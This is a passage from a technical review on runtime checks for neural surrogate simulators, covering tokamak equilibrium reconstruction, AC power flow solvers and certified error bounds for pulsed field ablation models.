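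Sensors outside the plasma hardly constrain the profiles, so reconstruction programs assume their general form. The widely used program EFIT builds the profiles from functions chosen in advance and fits their coefficients to the measurements (*EFIT tokamak equilibria with toroidal flow and anisotropic pressure*, 2013). For the NSTX-U tokamak, the version of EFIT that uses only magnetic sensors allows one such function for the pressure and three for $F$ (*Neural net modeling of equilibria in NSTX-U*, 2022). If the real pressure profile has a different form, the reference solution is wrong, and a network trained on it reproduces the error. A residual computed with the same profiles can still be close to zero. Turbulence models cause the same problem for wings.

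Even correct profiles and coil currents may not determine a unique equilibrium. In *Multiple solutions to the static forward free-boundary Grad-Shafranov problem on MAST-U*, Pentland (2025) found several equilibria that satisfy the equation in the geometry of a real tokamak, including deeply and shallowly confined plasmas. A network could therefore predict the wrong equilibrium and still have a residual of zero.

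### Outputs that cannot break the law

The flux function is one of many ways to satisfy a law by construction. In a two-dimensional flow of constant density, a network can predict a stream function $\chi$, which gives the velocities $u = \partial\chi/\partial y$ and $v = -\partial\chi/\partial x$. These velocities conserve mass for any $\chi$, so if the airfoil networks had predicted $\chi$, the mass residual would always have been zero. In three dimensions, *Physics Aware Neural Networks* (2026) obtains a divergence-free magnetic field as the curl of a predicted vector potential. A network for solid structures can predict a stress function whose second derivatives are stresses that balance automatically.

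*Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026) describes a version for grids, which many conventional plasma codes use. The program updates the magnetic flux through each face of a cell from voltages along the face's edges. Each edge borders two faces of the cell, and its voltage changes the outward flux through them by equal and opposite amounts, so the total flux out of the cell never changes.

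Projection reaches the same result by replacing a finished prediction with the closest one that obeys the law. In the two-tank example, the prediction of 1040 kg for A and 500 kg for B was 20 kg short of the required total. Projection adds 10 kg to each tank, giving 1050 kg and 510 kg. The true masses are 1040 kg and 520 kg, so this halves the error in B but makes A, which was right, 10 kg too heavy. The corrected prediction passes the global check, which the original would have failed.

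For a velocity or magnetic field, the projection splits the field into waves and removes the part of each wave that points along the wave's direction of travel. *Project and Generate* (2026) builds this step into neural operators for fluid flow and shows that it yields the closest divergence-free field. When nothing flows in or out, *LGNO* (2026) conserves the total by subtracting the average from the predicted change.

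A built-in correction greatly reduces the errors that a runtime check can measure. *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws* (2025) measured conservation errors for five networks before and after such a correction. On one test problem, the errors ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 before the correction and were below 0.000003 afterwards. The two networks with the largest errors before the correction had the smallest afterwards, so the remaining errors were useless for ranking the networks.

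### Benefits and costs of a guarantee

Enforcing zero magnetic divergence in a simulation prevents forces that do not exist and distorted waves. Enforcing conservation laws also stops errors in conserved totals from building up, and damping cannot remove these errors. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) found that, for a mixture that separates into two phases, a penalty during training was not enough to conserve the total over long simulations, but projecting every output was. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) found that building in the conservation of mass and momentum consistently improved accuracy over long simulations, especially in combination with symmetries such as rotation.

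But a prediction that is guaranteed to satisfy a conservation law can still be inaccurate. *Learning Incompressible 3D Flows from Sparse Samples* (2026) reports an experiment with two standard neural operators whose predicted flows had average divergences of 0.71 and 0.23. Projection removed the divergence completely, but the velocity errors rose by 2.9 and 2.5 percent. With one unusual dataset excluded, the errors changed by −0.3 and +0.7 percent. Even after projection, the operators were less accurate than the study's own method by factors of 2.1 and 3.6. The operator with the higher divergence was the more accurate of the two.

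*Learned Surrogates of Three-Dimensional Magnetohydrodynamic Turbulence* (2026) proves that projection cannot increase the total squared error over the whole field if the true field obeys the law exactly. The experiment instead averaged the distance between predicted and true velocities at chosen points, and its projection treats the flow as if it repeated beyond the edges of the domain. These differences probably explain the small increases in error.

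The assumption about the true field also matters in practice. *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) describes networks trained on simulations of plasma in space. A moderate penalty on divergence reduced the divergence without affecting the error in the magnetic field, but a very strong penalty pushed the divergence below its level in the reference data and made the field less accurate.

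Projecting onto a larger set of equations can help more. Rochman Sharabi and Louppe (2025), in *Enforcing governing equation constraints in neural PDE solvers via training-free projections*, adjusted predictions to satisfy the full governing equations over time. This reduced violations and gave better accuracy than training networks with a penalty on the residual. Unlike the zero-divergence condition, the full equations constrain how a field evolves, but once they are enforced, no part of their residual can be used to test the predictions.

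### Measuring the violation before removing it

A program can keep both the guarantee and the test by recording how far each projection moves the prediction. In the tank example, the projection moves both masses by 10 kg, a distance of $\sqrt{10^2+10^2} \approx 14$ kg. The original error was 20 kg and the remaining error is also about 14 kg. The three are related as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

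$$20^2 = 14.1^2 + 14.1^2$$

This holds for any projection of this kind when the true state obeys the law, so the original error was at least as large as the shift. If a controller can tolerate an error of 10 kg and the projection moves the prediction by 14 kg, the original prediction must have been unacceptable. A small shift doesn't show that the prediction was acceptable, because the remaining error could have any size.

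A network that predicts $\psi$ or a vector potential has no divergence violation to record, but one that predicts the magnetic field directly can. *PHASE* (2026) predicts the field directly, because calculating electric currents from a potential requires an extra derivative, and then projects it to remove the divergence. The network in *Learned Surrogates of Three-Dimensional Magnetohydrodynamic Turbulence* also projects its field at every step of a simulation, and its training penalises the divergence of the raw output. With either network, a program could measure the violation before projection at runtime and raise an alarm if it is unusually large. No one appears to have tested how well this would identify bad predictions.

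### Comparing the prediction with magnetic sensors

For a network that predicts $\psi$, magnetic sensors provide a better test than the divergence. The KSTAR tokamak has 68 coils that measure the local field, 22 loops that measure flux, and a coil around the plasma that measures its total current, according to *Bayesian neural network for plasma equilibria* (2023). A program can use the predicted $\psi$ to calculate what each sensor should read. The field around a closed path, for instance, gives the current inside it, which should match the measured plasma current. *Deep neural network Grad-Shafranov solver constrained with measured magnetic signals* (2019) presents a KSTAR network designed to satisfy both the measurements and the Grad–Shafranov equation.

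The network's output can fail the comparison with the sensor readings even when the network receives those readings as input, as the TCV network does, because nothing forces the two to agree. Withholding a few sensors from the network would make the test more independent. The test works best near the plasma's edge, which matters most for shape control, because very different currents in the core can produce nearly the same readings outside. Grandin and colleagues found larger errors in the core.

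The Grad–Shafranov equation could also help near the edge. Almost no current flows between the plasma and the vessel wall, so the equation's right side is nearly zero there and the check needs no profiles.

If a check rejects a prediction, TCV already has two reconstruction programs that could serve as a fallback. The coarse one runs within the 0.1-millisecond cycle, and the more accurate one takes about five cycles. Compared with a full offline reconstruction, the average error in $\psi$ on 14 unseen discharges was 13.6 milliwebers for the coarse program, 6.8 for the more accurate one and 1.1 for the network. In a simulation of a controller that normally uses the coarse program to locate a key point on the plasma's edge, the position error was 2.11 millimetres with that program and 2.06 with the network. The coarse program may therefore be a good enough fallback for some controllers. So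 far, the network has run on the real machine but has not controlled the plasma.

### Checking a prediction by reversing it

Another test, called cycle consistency, needs neither sensors nor conservation laws. Diaw, De Pascuale and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas*, trained a network to predict temperature, density and flow at the plasma's edge from five settings, including heating power and gas injection rate. To check a plasma state, a program searches for the settings from which the network would predict that state, then runs the network with those settings. If the result does not match the original state, either the network cannot represent that state or the search has failed.

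Diaw and colleagues also trained a second network to recover the settings from the plasma, and penalised the pair when the recovered settings did not match the originals. With this penalty, the consistency between the two, measured by $R^2$ (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.59 to 0.99, while the prediction error stayed about the same.

A consistent pair can still be wrong. Suppose the true temperature is 10 times the heating power, but the network has learned a factor of 12. For a power of 5, it predicts 60 instead of 50, and dividing by 12 returns exactly 5. Given a measured temperature of 50, the search finds a power of 4.17, which reproduces the measurement. The mistake is visible only when this power is compared with the known setting of 5. Diaw and colleagues warn that a good reconstruction does not guarantee correct settings, because different settings can produce similar plasmas. In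 their tests on simulated plasmas, the recovered settings correlated with the true ones at 0.97 or better.

The search is too slow for a fast controller. It takes 1,200 steps from each of five starting points, and a single prediction takes 16 milliseconds on one processor core. The second network could return an estimate in one pass, but Diaw and colleagues use it only to start the search.

They list as a limitation that their network does not enforce conservation of particles, momentum and energy. For now, those laws could therefore still serve as runtime tests. A particle balance would also need a separate model to supply the rate at which neutral gas turns into plasma.

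## Power grids: when the equations determine the whole answer

A power grid has one balance equation for every unknown, so the equations nearly determine the whole answer, and a program can evaluate them in a single pass over the list of lines. They constrain a prediction far more than the divergence check on a predicted flux function, which passes no matter what the network predicts.

A grid consists of nodes, where power stations, towns or factories connect, and the lines between them. The grid stores almost no energy, so the power that each node sends into its lines must equal the generation minus the demand there. An AC power flow calculation finds the voltages at which this balance holds at every node. Grid operators use it to check, for example, whether the failure of one line would overload another. They repeat the calculation for many possible failures and demand forecasts, so researchers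 train neural networks to do it faster. Each case is separate, so errors do not build up from one prediction to the next as they do in a long simulation.

The voltage at a node rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Two numbers describe it: the magnitude $V$, and the angle $\theta$, which measures how far its cycle runs ahead of the cycle at a reference node. Power also has two parts. Active power $P$ does useful work, while reactive power $Q$ moves back and forth between equipment and lines and helps to hold the voltage up. Node $i$ sends this much of each into its lines:

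$$P_i = V_i \sum_j V_j\,\big(G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big)$$

$$Q_i = V_i \sum_j V_j\,\big(G_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j) - B_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big)$$

The constants $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ come from the resistance and reactance (opposition to alternating current caused by a line's magnetic field) of the lines. The residuals at a node are the $P$ and $Q$ it should send, given its generation and demand, minus the values from these formulas.

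At a node with only demand, the operator knows $P$ and $Q$ but not $V$ and $\theta$, so two equations match two unknowns. A power station controls $P$ and $V$, which leaves the equation for $P$ to determine the one unknown, $\theta$. One station, at the slack node, sets the reference angle and covers whatever power the lines lose, so its node has no unknown voltage and needs no equation. This check therefore has as many equations as unknowns, unlike the airfoil check.

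The residual floor is also practically zero, because the check uses the same equations as the conventional solver, with no coarser mesh in between. In *PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for neural power flow solvers, the conventional solver left an average imbalance of 0.0004 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit for combined active and reactive power) per node on a 118-node grid. The best of the three neural solvers left 4 MVA, about 10,000 times more.

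Some residuals are still zero whatever the network predicts. The program calculates a station's reactive power from the predicted voltages, so the reactive balance at that node always holds. Stiasny and Cremer (2026), in *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers*, found that this was true of a third of the reactive residuals on a nine-node grid with three stations. An error in a nearby voltage then makes the station's calculated reactive output wrong, and the program can compare that output with the station's limits or its meter. Stiasny and Cremer instead model each station as a source whose current depends on the voltage, so every node has a residual that can be nonzero.

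### Two nodes and one line

Suppose a power station supplies a town through one line with no resistance and a reactance of 0.5. Both ends hold their voltage at 1, the rated value. If the station's angle is $\delta$ ahead of the town's, the line carries

$$P = \frac{\sin\delta}{0.5} = 2\sin\delta$$

The town needs 1 unit, or 100 megawatts, so $\sin\delta$ must be 0.5. Both 30° and 150° satisfy this, and both have a residual of exactly zero.

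Only 30° is stable. If the station's rotor drifts slightly ahead at 30°, the line carries more power, which brakes the rotor and brings it back. At 150°, the same drift reduces the power the line carries. The turbine keeps pushing just as hard, so the rotor speeds up and drifts further ahead.

The same one-degree error also has very different effects on the residual, depending on how heavily loaded the line is:

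| True angle | Power carried | Residual if the prediction is 1° too high | Predicted angles near the true one that pass a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.00 | 0.030 | 29.7° to 30.3° |
| 60° | 1.73 | 0.017 | 59.4° to 60.6° |
| 85° | 1.99 | 0.003 | 82.4° to 97.6° |

The line can carry at most 2 units, at 90°. Near that limit, a large change in angle hardly changes the power, so the check becomes less sensitive as the operator's margin shrinks. At 85°, the threshold accepts angles across a range of more than 15°, about half of which is unstable.

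The residual changes by $2\cos\delta$ for each radian of error, so the stability constant is $1/(2\cos\delta)$, which is 0.58 at 30° and 5.7 at 85°. A program can calculate it for each prediction, which is an advantage over the airfoil and turbulent plasma cases. On a larger grid, a matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of the slope, and its smallest singular value is the least the residual can change per unit of error. As demand grows, voltages fall until the equations have no solution, a limit called voltage collapse. *Newton's Lantern* (Bose, Hilmarsson and Suri, 2026) explains that the smallest singular value shrinks to zero as the grid approaches this limit. Engineers already use this value as a warning sign of instability.

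Neural solvers do worst near the stability limit. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a network from IBM, Hydro-Québec and several universities on the 118-node benchmark. The network's average imbalance was 0.0027 units in normal cases and 0.22 at the stability limit, about 80 times more. Some voltage errors cause a smaller imbalance near the limit, so the voltage errors may have grown by an even larger factor.

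### Several answers with zero residual

Larger grids can have many solutions. *Investigating the Maximum Number of Real Solutions to the Power Flow Equations* (2016) gives a four-node grid without losses that has 16. In the cases that *The Distribution of the Number of Real Solutions* (2020) tabulates, the most common number of solutions was 148. Many of these are low-voltage solutions, which deliver the same power to the customer at a much lower voltage and a much higher current. These solutions have zero residual, even though no operator would want to run a grid that way.

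Stability does not always identify the right answer either. For example, eight nodes can form a ring, joined by lines like the one above, with no generation or demand and every voltage held at 1. If all the angles are equal, no power flows. But each node can also be 45° ahead of the next, because eight steps of 45° make a full circle. Every line then carries $2\sin 45° = 1.41$ units, so 141 megawatts circulate around the ring without supplying any demand. Every residual is zero because each node passes on as much power as it receives, and the state is stable because the angle difference across each line is below 90°. *Synchronized states of power grids and oscillator networks by convex optimization* (2024) distinguishes such solutions by their winding numbers, which count the full turns that the angles make around each loop.

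A program can rule out most of these alternative solutions with little computation by checking that voltages are near their rated values, that the angle difference across each line does not exceed 90° and that the angles make no full turn around any loop. A network trained only on normal solutions is unlikely to produce an alternative solution by itself. However, the conventional solver can produce one if it starts from a poor prediction, and *Physics-Constrained Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists this among its main weaknesses.

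### Errors that resemble another normal day

Suppose a row of 50 nodes is connected to a slack node at one end, and every line has a reactance of 0.01. A learned simulator returns the exact solution for loads that are 1 megawatt too high at every node. The residual is 1 megawatt at each node. But the flow on the first line is wrong by 50 megawatts, the flow on the next by 49, and so on, and the angle errors add up along the row to 7.3° at the far end.

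Now suppose the prediction is right everywhere except at one node in the middle, whose angle is off by 1°. The flow on each of its two lines is wrong by about 175 megawatts, so the residual at that node is about 350 megawatts. The peak error is a seventh the size of the previous error's, but the residual is hundreds of times larger, because an error shared between neighbours mostly cancels from the flows.

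Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, measured the effect on a 2,224-node model of Great Britain's grid. They solved 37,022 operating points with a conventional solver and trained four neural solvers on a third of them. From the training solutions they extracted 16 patterns of variation in the voltage magnitudes and 16 in the angles, and each set accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its quantity. Any error splits into a combination of these patterns and a remainder.

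Kim and colleagues compared random errors of the same size from inside and outside the patterns at 128 operating points. Errors outside the patterns changed the residual by a median of 1,563 times as much as errors inside them. For the networks' actual errors, the ratio was smaller, ranging from 4.7 to 576. Errors that look like a different but normal state of the grid are therefore the hardest to detect with a residual, and an operator would also find them the most believable.

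The simplest test in the study makes the same point. Kim and colleagues scored a "prediction" that ignores the operating conditions and returns each node's average voltage and angle. The imbalance is the average per node, in units of 100 MVA:

| Prediction | Angle error, original | Angle error, bias removed | Angle error, projected | Imbalance, original | Imbalance, bias removed | Imbalance, projected |
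|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each node | 6.8° | – | – | 0.121 | – | – |
| PIGNN-GC | 1.1° | 0.78° | 0.84° | 0.316 | 0.167 | 0.055 |
| GridSFM | 2.3° | 1.78° | 1.81° | 0.269 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| gridfm-graphkit | 0.39° | 0.37° | 0.50° | 0.093 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| LUMINA | 2.7° | 1.44° | 1.28° | 1.299 | 0.214 | 0.067 |

The average violated the power balance less than three of the four original networks did, although its angle error was 6.8° and theirs were 1.1° to 2.7°. Those three networks had slightly larger errors in voltage magnitude than the average, which might explain their larger imbalances. With the bias (each node's average error on the training data) removed, PIGNN-GC and LUMINA had smaller errors than the average in both magnitude and angle, but still had larger imbalances. Any threshold high enough to accept these two networks would therefore also accept the average,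 which takes no account of today's demand.

The projected columns give results for predictions after a program has kept only the part that the 16 patterns can represent. The imbalance fell by 38 to 69 percent compared with the bias-corrected predictions, and the errors in voltage magnitude fell for all four networks. The angle error fell only for LUMINA. For gridfm-graphkit it rose from 0.37° to 0.50° while the imbalance fell by 40 percent, because the projection discarded more real variation than error. For the other two, the rise in angle error was small compared with the differences between training runs.

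Like satisfying a law by construction, projection also makes the residual less useful as a test, because it removes the errors that affect the residual most. Much of the remaining residual comes from the projection itself. When Kim and colleagues projected the conventional solver's solutions, the results had an imbalance of about 0.042.

The patterns come from past solutions, so they may not hold on an unusual day. When Kim and colleagues shifted demand between 14 zones without changing the national total, PIGNN-GC's projected imbalance rose from 0.058 to 0.100. Refitting the bias and the patterns on data from the new conditions reduced it to 0.068.

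### Flagging a bad prediction

The simplest use of a residual at runtime is to pick out predictions for a conventional solver to recompute. Stiasny and Cremer found on their nine-node grid that predictions with unusually large errors also had large residuals, which made them easy to spot. For large grids, Puech and colleagues propose using the network to evaluate every scenario and the solver to recompute those with a high residual or a violated limit. They have not tested how many bad predictions this would catch.

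Any such alarm should use the worst node as well as the average. The original gridfm-graphkit network had an average imbalance of 9 MVA, but the worst node across all test cases was off by nearly 2,000 MVA, the output of two large power stations. Puech and colleagues found the same gap in all the networks they compared, including their own.

A threshold on the raw residual will also be too lenient near the stability limit, as the two-node example showed. A better check would use the Jacobian to convert the residual into an estimated voltage error, and would raise an alarm whenever the Jacobian's smallest singular value is too low for that estimate to be reliable.

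### Repairing a prediction

A program can also use the residual to correct the simulator's output. Because a correct solution leaves almost no residual and there is one equation per unknown, the program can solve for the error that would produce the residual and subtract it. Conventional solvers repeat this step until the residual is practically zero, a procedure called the Newton–Raphson method.

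In the two-node example, suppose the true angle is 30° and the network predicts 35°. The residual is −0.147 and the slope is 1.638 per radian, so the Newton correction is −5.15° and the new angle is 29.85°. A second step reaches 30.00°. If the true angle is 85° and the network predicts 89°, the prediction is only 4° off, but the slope is almost zero, so the correction is −12° and the new angle of 77° is twice as far off as the prediction. From 92°, Newton steps lead to 95°, which is the unstable solution for the same power.

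Kim and colleagues applied a single Newton step to the projected predictions of all four networks. It cut the angle errors by factors of 11 to 31, to less than 0.1°, and the average imbalance to less than 0.2 MVA. Without the projection, the step overshot badly in one of LUMINA's three training runs. For GridSFM without projection, the step cut the imbalance by 97 percent, but the error in voltage magnitude was no smaller than before (0.012, compared with 0.011), so a lower residual does not by itself show that a repair has made a prediction more accurate.

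The residual also does not predict how easily Newton's method will reach the solution. Bose and colleagues trained networks to supply its starting points on 30 heavily loaded cases of a 2,000-node grid. Of the three trained versions, their own network gave starting points with the largest imbalance and the greatest distance from the solution, but these needed the fewest steps, averaging 14.0 compared with 14.7 and 14.9. Newton's method failed in all 30 cases when started from a standard linear approximation, even though that was closer to the solution than any of the networks' starting points. Bose and colleagues prove that the number of steps depends on the direction of the starting error, and that the region from which the method converges shrinks as the smallest singular value does.

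In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) build the solver into the prediction. A later version of their network predicts only what operators can set, the stations' active power and voltages, and Newton's method computes everything else. The residual is then below 0.00001 whenever the method converges, so a failure to converge serves as the alarm instead. They can also move a prediction to the nearest state that satisfies all the equations and limits. They prove that this state is unique if the prediction is close enough to the optimum, but the allowed distance also shrinks with a smallest singular value.

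Test-time refinement adjusts the network instead of its answer. For each new case, the method in Dogoulis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates*, makes a few small changes to some of the network's weights, each in the direction that reduces the squared residual. On a 1,354-node grid, this cut one network's typical active-power residual from 56.0 to 1.3. Dogoulis and colleagues did not report voltage errors, so it is unclear how much closer the predictions came to the truth.

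A gradient step reduces each error roughly in proportion to the square of its effect on the residual, so an error with 1,563 times the effect of another shrinks about 2.4 million times as fast, and the other hardly changes. A Newton step corrects both. The ratio will differ if the refinement adjusts weights instead of voltages. The refinement also penalises voltages and line flows beyond their limits, which are not part of the power flow equations. If losing a line really would overload its neighbour, the true solution breaks a limit, and the penalty pulls the prediction away from the overload that the operator needs to know about.

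The conventional solver is a more practical fallback here than for plasma or turbulent flow. In Dogoulis and colleagues' tests, the solver took 19 milliseconds on a 14-node grid and 69 on a 1,354-node grid, where prediction and refinement together took about 30. On small grids there may be no reason to use a network. When Puech and colleagues let the solver use all the cores of a large processor, their fastest network was at most about twice as fast on grids of up to 500 nodes, but 28 to 29 times as fast on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 nodes. Starting the solver from a good prediction does not always help. In *WARP* (2026), Newton's method needed 4 steps from a standard start on a 118-node grid, and an average of 4.5 when it started from the known solution.

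### When the map of the grid is out of date

All these calculations assume that the list of lines and their properties is correct. Suppose the line between the station and the town is really two parallel lines, each with a reactance of 1, for a combined reactance of 0.5. One of them fails, but the control room's map still shows both. The network predicts 30°, and the residual is zero because the check uses the outdated map. The surviving line carries only $\sin\delta$ units, so it needs an angle of 90° to deliver the 1 unit that the town uses, which leaves the grid with no margin.

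The same prediction would have a residual of 0.5 with the correct map, but without that map only a measurement can reveal the failure. The incorrect map implies that each line carries half a unit, so a meter reading of a full unit on the surviving line contradicts it. Newton steps and test-time refinement cannot help, because they move the prediction towards the solution for the wrong grid.

Control rooms make this comparison through state estimation, which finds the voltages that best fit all the meter readings under the power flow equations. If the grid model is wrong, the readings don't fit the equations, and the software may attribute the mismatch to faulty meters. Puech and colleagues generated readings from grids whose line properties differed from those the estimator used, as happens when lines heat up and sag. The standard method rejected valid readings as faulty and failed to find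 a solution more often as the mismatch grew. Their neural network, which learned from data and does not strictly enforce the equations, performed better relative to the standard method as the mismatch grew.

A learned solver can also inherit the map's errors through its training, just as airfoil networks inherit a turbulence model's errors. Puech and colleagues adapted their network to the real Hydro-Québec grid using 15,000 snapshots from the company's state estimator, which relies on such a map.

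The readings and the map can agree even when one or both are wrong. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that deliberately coordinated false measurements can leave a state estimator's residual unchanged.

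## Heart ablation: turning exact charge conservation into a guaranteed error bound

For steady electric current in heart tissue, a program can compute a guaranteed upper limit on the error of any prediction without the true answer. On a power grid, a program can only estimate the voltage error from a residual, and the estimate becomes unreliable near the stability limit. The heart tissue method needs a predicted current that conserves charge exactly. Building this law into the output therefore makes a stronger check possible, whereas building a law into the output of the tokamak networks left a check that no prediction could fail.

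Cardiologists treat some heart rhythm disorders by destroying small areas of heart muscle. In pulsed field ablation, electrodes on a catheter deliver high-voltage pulses that kill cells wherever the electric field exceeds a lethal threshold. Engineers compute the field and count tissue above the threshold as treated. They use these predictions to compare catheter designs, choose voltages and, increasingly, support submissions to regulators. The predictions are used for planning, not closed-loop control, so a check can take a second or more. An error in the computed field could still lead a planner to choose a voltage that leaves target tissue alive or damages nearby tissue.

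*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) develops the check for conventional solvers, and a companion paper, *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026), applies it to learned simulators. In the main test problem, a metal electrode with a radius of 1.25 mm touches heart muscle and is surrounded by blood, with a grounded boundary 50 mm away. The unknown is the voltage $u$ at every point. By Ohm's law, the current density is $\sigma\nabla u$, up to a sign convention, where $\sigma$ is the conductivity and $\nabla u$ is the voltage gradient. Charge does not build up anywhere, so $\nabla\cdot(\sigma\nabla u) = 0$.

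### Two fields and the gap between them

The solver or network returns two fields, which together form a certificate. The first is a potential $v$ that has exactly the right voltages on the electrode and the ground, but its current $\sigma\nabla v$ may not conserve charge. The second is a current $F$ that never crosses an insulating surface and conserves charge exactly, because the program computes it from a stream function. However, $F$ may not correspond to any potential.

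If $\sigma\nabla v$ and $F$ were equal everywhere, all the laws would hold and $v$ would be the true voltage. The checker therefore measures the gap between them:

$$\eta = \|\sigma\nabla v - F\|, \qquad \|X\|^2 = \int \frac{|X|^2}{\sigma}\,dV$$

The squared size $\|X\|^2$ is the heat that a current $X$ would release per second in the tissue. Prager and Synge proved in 1947 that

$$\|\sigma\nabla v - \sigma\nabla u\|^2 + \|F - \sigma\nabla u\|^2 = \eta^2$$

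The first term is the squared error of the potential's current, and the second is the squared error of $F$. Each error is therefore at most $\eta$, with no stability constant.

A simple circuit shows why. A 12 V battery drives a current through a 2 Ω and a 4 Ω resistor in series. The true current is 2 A, with voltage drops of 4 V and 8 V. A network predicts drops of 6 V and 6 V, which correctly add up to 12 V but imply currents of 3 A and 1.5 A. It also predicts a conserved current of 2.5 A through both resistors. The squared size of a difference is the resistance times the squared current difference, summed over both resistors:

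| Difference | In the 2 Ω resistor | In the 4 Ω resistor | Squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two predictions | 0.5 A | −1 A | 4.5 W |
| Error of the potential's current | 1 A | −0.5 A | 3 W |
| Error of the conserved current | 0.5 A | 0.5 A | 1.5 W |

The two errors add up to the gap because their cross terms cancel. The voltage errors, +2 V and −2 V, sum to zero because the 12 V total is exact. The current error is the same in both resistors because current is conserved, so its products with the two voltage errors also sum to zero. In tissue, the cross terms cancel because the boundary voltages and charge conservation are exact, and the bound would fail if either were not.

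The two fields also bound the resistance from both sides. The predicted voltages would release 27 W of heat. The true voltages release the least heat of any distribution with the same total, so the resistance is at least 12²/27 = 5.3 Ω. The conserved current would release 37.5 W, and dividing by the square of 2.5 A gives an upper limit of 6 Ω. This equals the true resistance because the same current must pass through both resistors. In tissue, current can spread along many paths, and a conserved current that follows the wrong ones makes the limit too high.

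### What the checker does

The checker is a small program that never runs the solver. It reads the certificate and a written specification of the geometry, conductivities and voltages. First, it compares the boundary values with the specification and rejects the certificate if any differs by even a billionth. Then it integrates the gap over every cell. It stores each number with a limit on its rounding error, so the final bounds account for rounding.

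The specification takes about 220 lines of code and the checker about 790, few enough for a person to read. A user has to trust these lines and two standard numerical libraries, but not the solver or network.

For a conventional solution, the checker proved that the impedance (the resistance between electrode and ground) lies between 93.950274 and 93.950276 Ω. Dovelos also divided the tissue into ring-shaped tiles 0.25 mm wide and computed bounds on the field in each. A tile counts as treated if its whole range lies above the lethal threshold, and as spared if the whole range lies below it. At 1,000 V and a threshold of 700 V/cm, the treated region is between 3.50 and 3.75 mm deep, with only five tiles undecided.

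These bounds apply to the root-mean-square field of a tile, so a spared tile can still contain points above the threshold. To protect a nearby structure, a planner would need bounds at every point, which the method does not yet provide.

### Wrong programs that pass a convergence study

Engineers often test a simulation with a mesh convergence study, in which they repeat it on finer and finer grids and check that the answer settles. A program that solves the wrong equations can still pass this test. Dovelos introduced five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct solver written by the language model Claude Opus 5.5. All five buggy versions passed the convergence study, but the checker caught every one.

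| Bug | Reported impedance | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulating instead of grounded | 94.16 Ω | rejected: wrong boundary values |
| Only the bottom face of the electrode carries the voltage | 390.9 Ω | rejected: wrong boundary values |
| Conductivities of blood and tissue swapped | 136.7 Ω | refuted: true value is 88.62–93.98 Ω |
| Ring-shaped cells treated as flat | 0.393 Ω | refuted: true value is 40.34–93.98 Ω |
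| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 Ω | refuted: true value is 93.90–93.98 Ω |

The first bug changes the impedance by only 0.2 percent, too little to notice from the number alone. With the last bug, the voltages are right and only the reported impedance is wrong, which is why the range is so narrow.

The solver returned only a potential, so a separate program calculated the best-fitting conserved current, which took about as long as solving the original problem. That program supplied the upper limit of 93.98 Ω. This method would give an accurate upper limit even for a potential of zero everywhere away from the boundary, so only the lower limit and $\eta$ test the solver.

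The checker can also be inconclusive. In an earlier test, Dovelos let a solver with swapped conductivities supply its own current. The proven range, 88.6 to 220.9 Ω, contained the wrong value of 136.8 Ω. The only sign of the error was that the range was ten million times as wide as the correct solver's.

### Learned simulators inside and outside their training range

As in the power grid study, Dovelos built the first learned simulators on a reduced basis, a small set of field patterns extracted from conventional solutions. Each network predicts how much of each pattern to add, separately for the potential and the stream function. Boundary values are exact, so every prediction is a valid certificate. One network takes the ratio of blood to tissue conductivity as input, and another also takes the electrode length.

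Dovelos compared the proven ranges for the impedance with 90 percent conformal intervals, which use past errors to set their width:

| Network | Test cases | Width of the proven range | Proven range contains the true value | Conformal interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | inside the training range | up to 0.0021% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One input | outside | 0.8–15% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
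| Two inputs | inside the training range | up to 0.0019% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two inputs | outside | 0.27–25% | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Outside the training range, the errors were at least nine times larger than the conformal intervals allowed. The proven ranges became wider but still contained the true value in all 14 cases, because the theorem holds for any certificate, however the network produced it. Users can also judge how much to trust a prediction by the width of its range.

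The first network also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number, and the checker proved that number wrong in every test. Inside the training range, it was off by 0.02 to 0.9 percent, a far larger error than that of the impedance calculated from the same network's fields.

A tight bound on the impedance does not guarantee a useful map of the treated tissue. A 1 percent error in the field changes the impedance by only about 0.01 percent, because the impedance error scales with the square of the field error. But the bound for each tile must allow for half of $\eta$ falling in that tile. For the smallest tiles, on the electrode's axis, an $\eta$ of 0.001 at 1 V gives an uncertainty of about ±1,400 V/cm at 1,000 V, twice the lethal threshold. Inside the training range, $\eta$ for the two-input network was between 0.00009 and 0.0011. The checker could give both an upper and a lower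 bound on the depth of the treated region in only 6 of 12 tests.

### Small pointwise errors, useless bounds

Dovelos also trained a neural operator that predicts the voltage freely at every grid point. In a test inside the training range, its median error was 0.36 millivolts for an electrode at 1 V. Yet the proven ranges for the impedance were at least 1,000 times wider than the impedance, and the impedance calculated from the predicted voltage was 98 to 99 percent too low.

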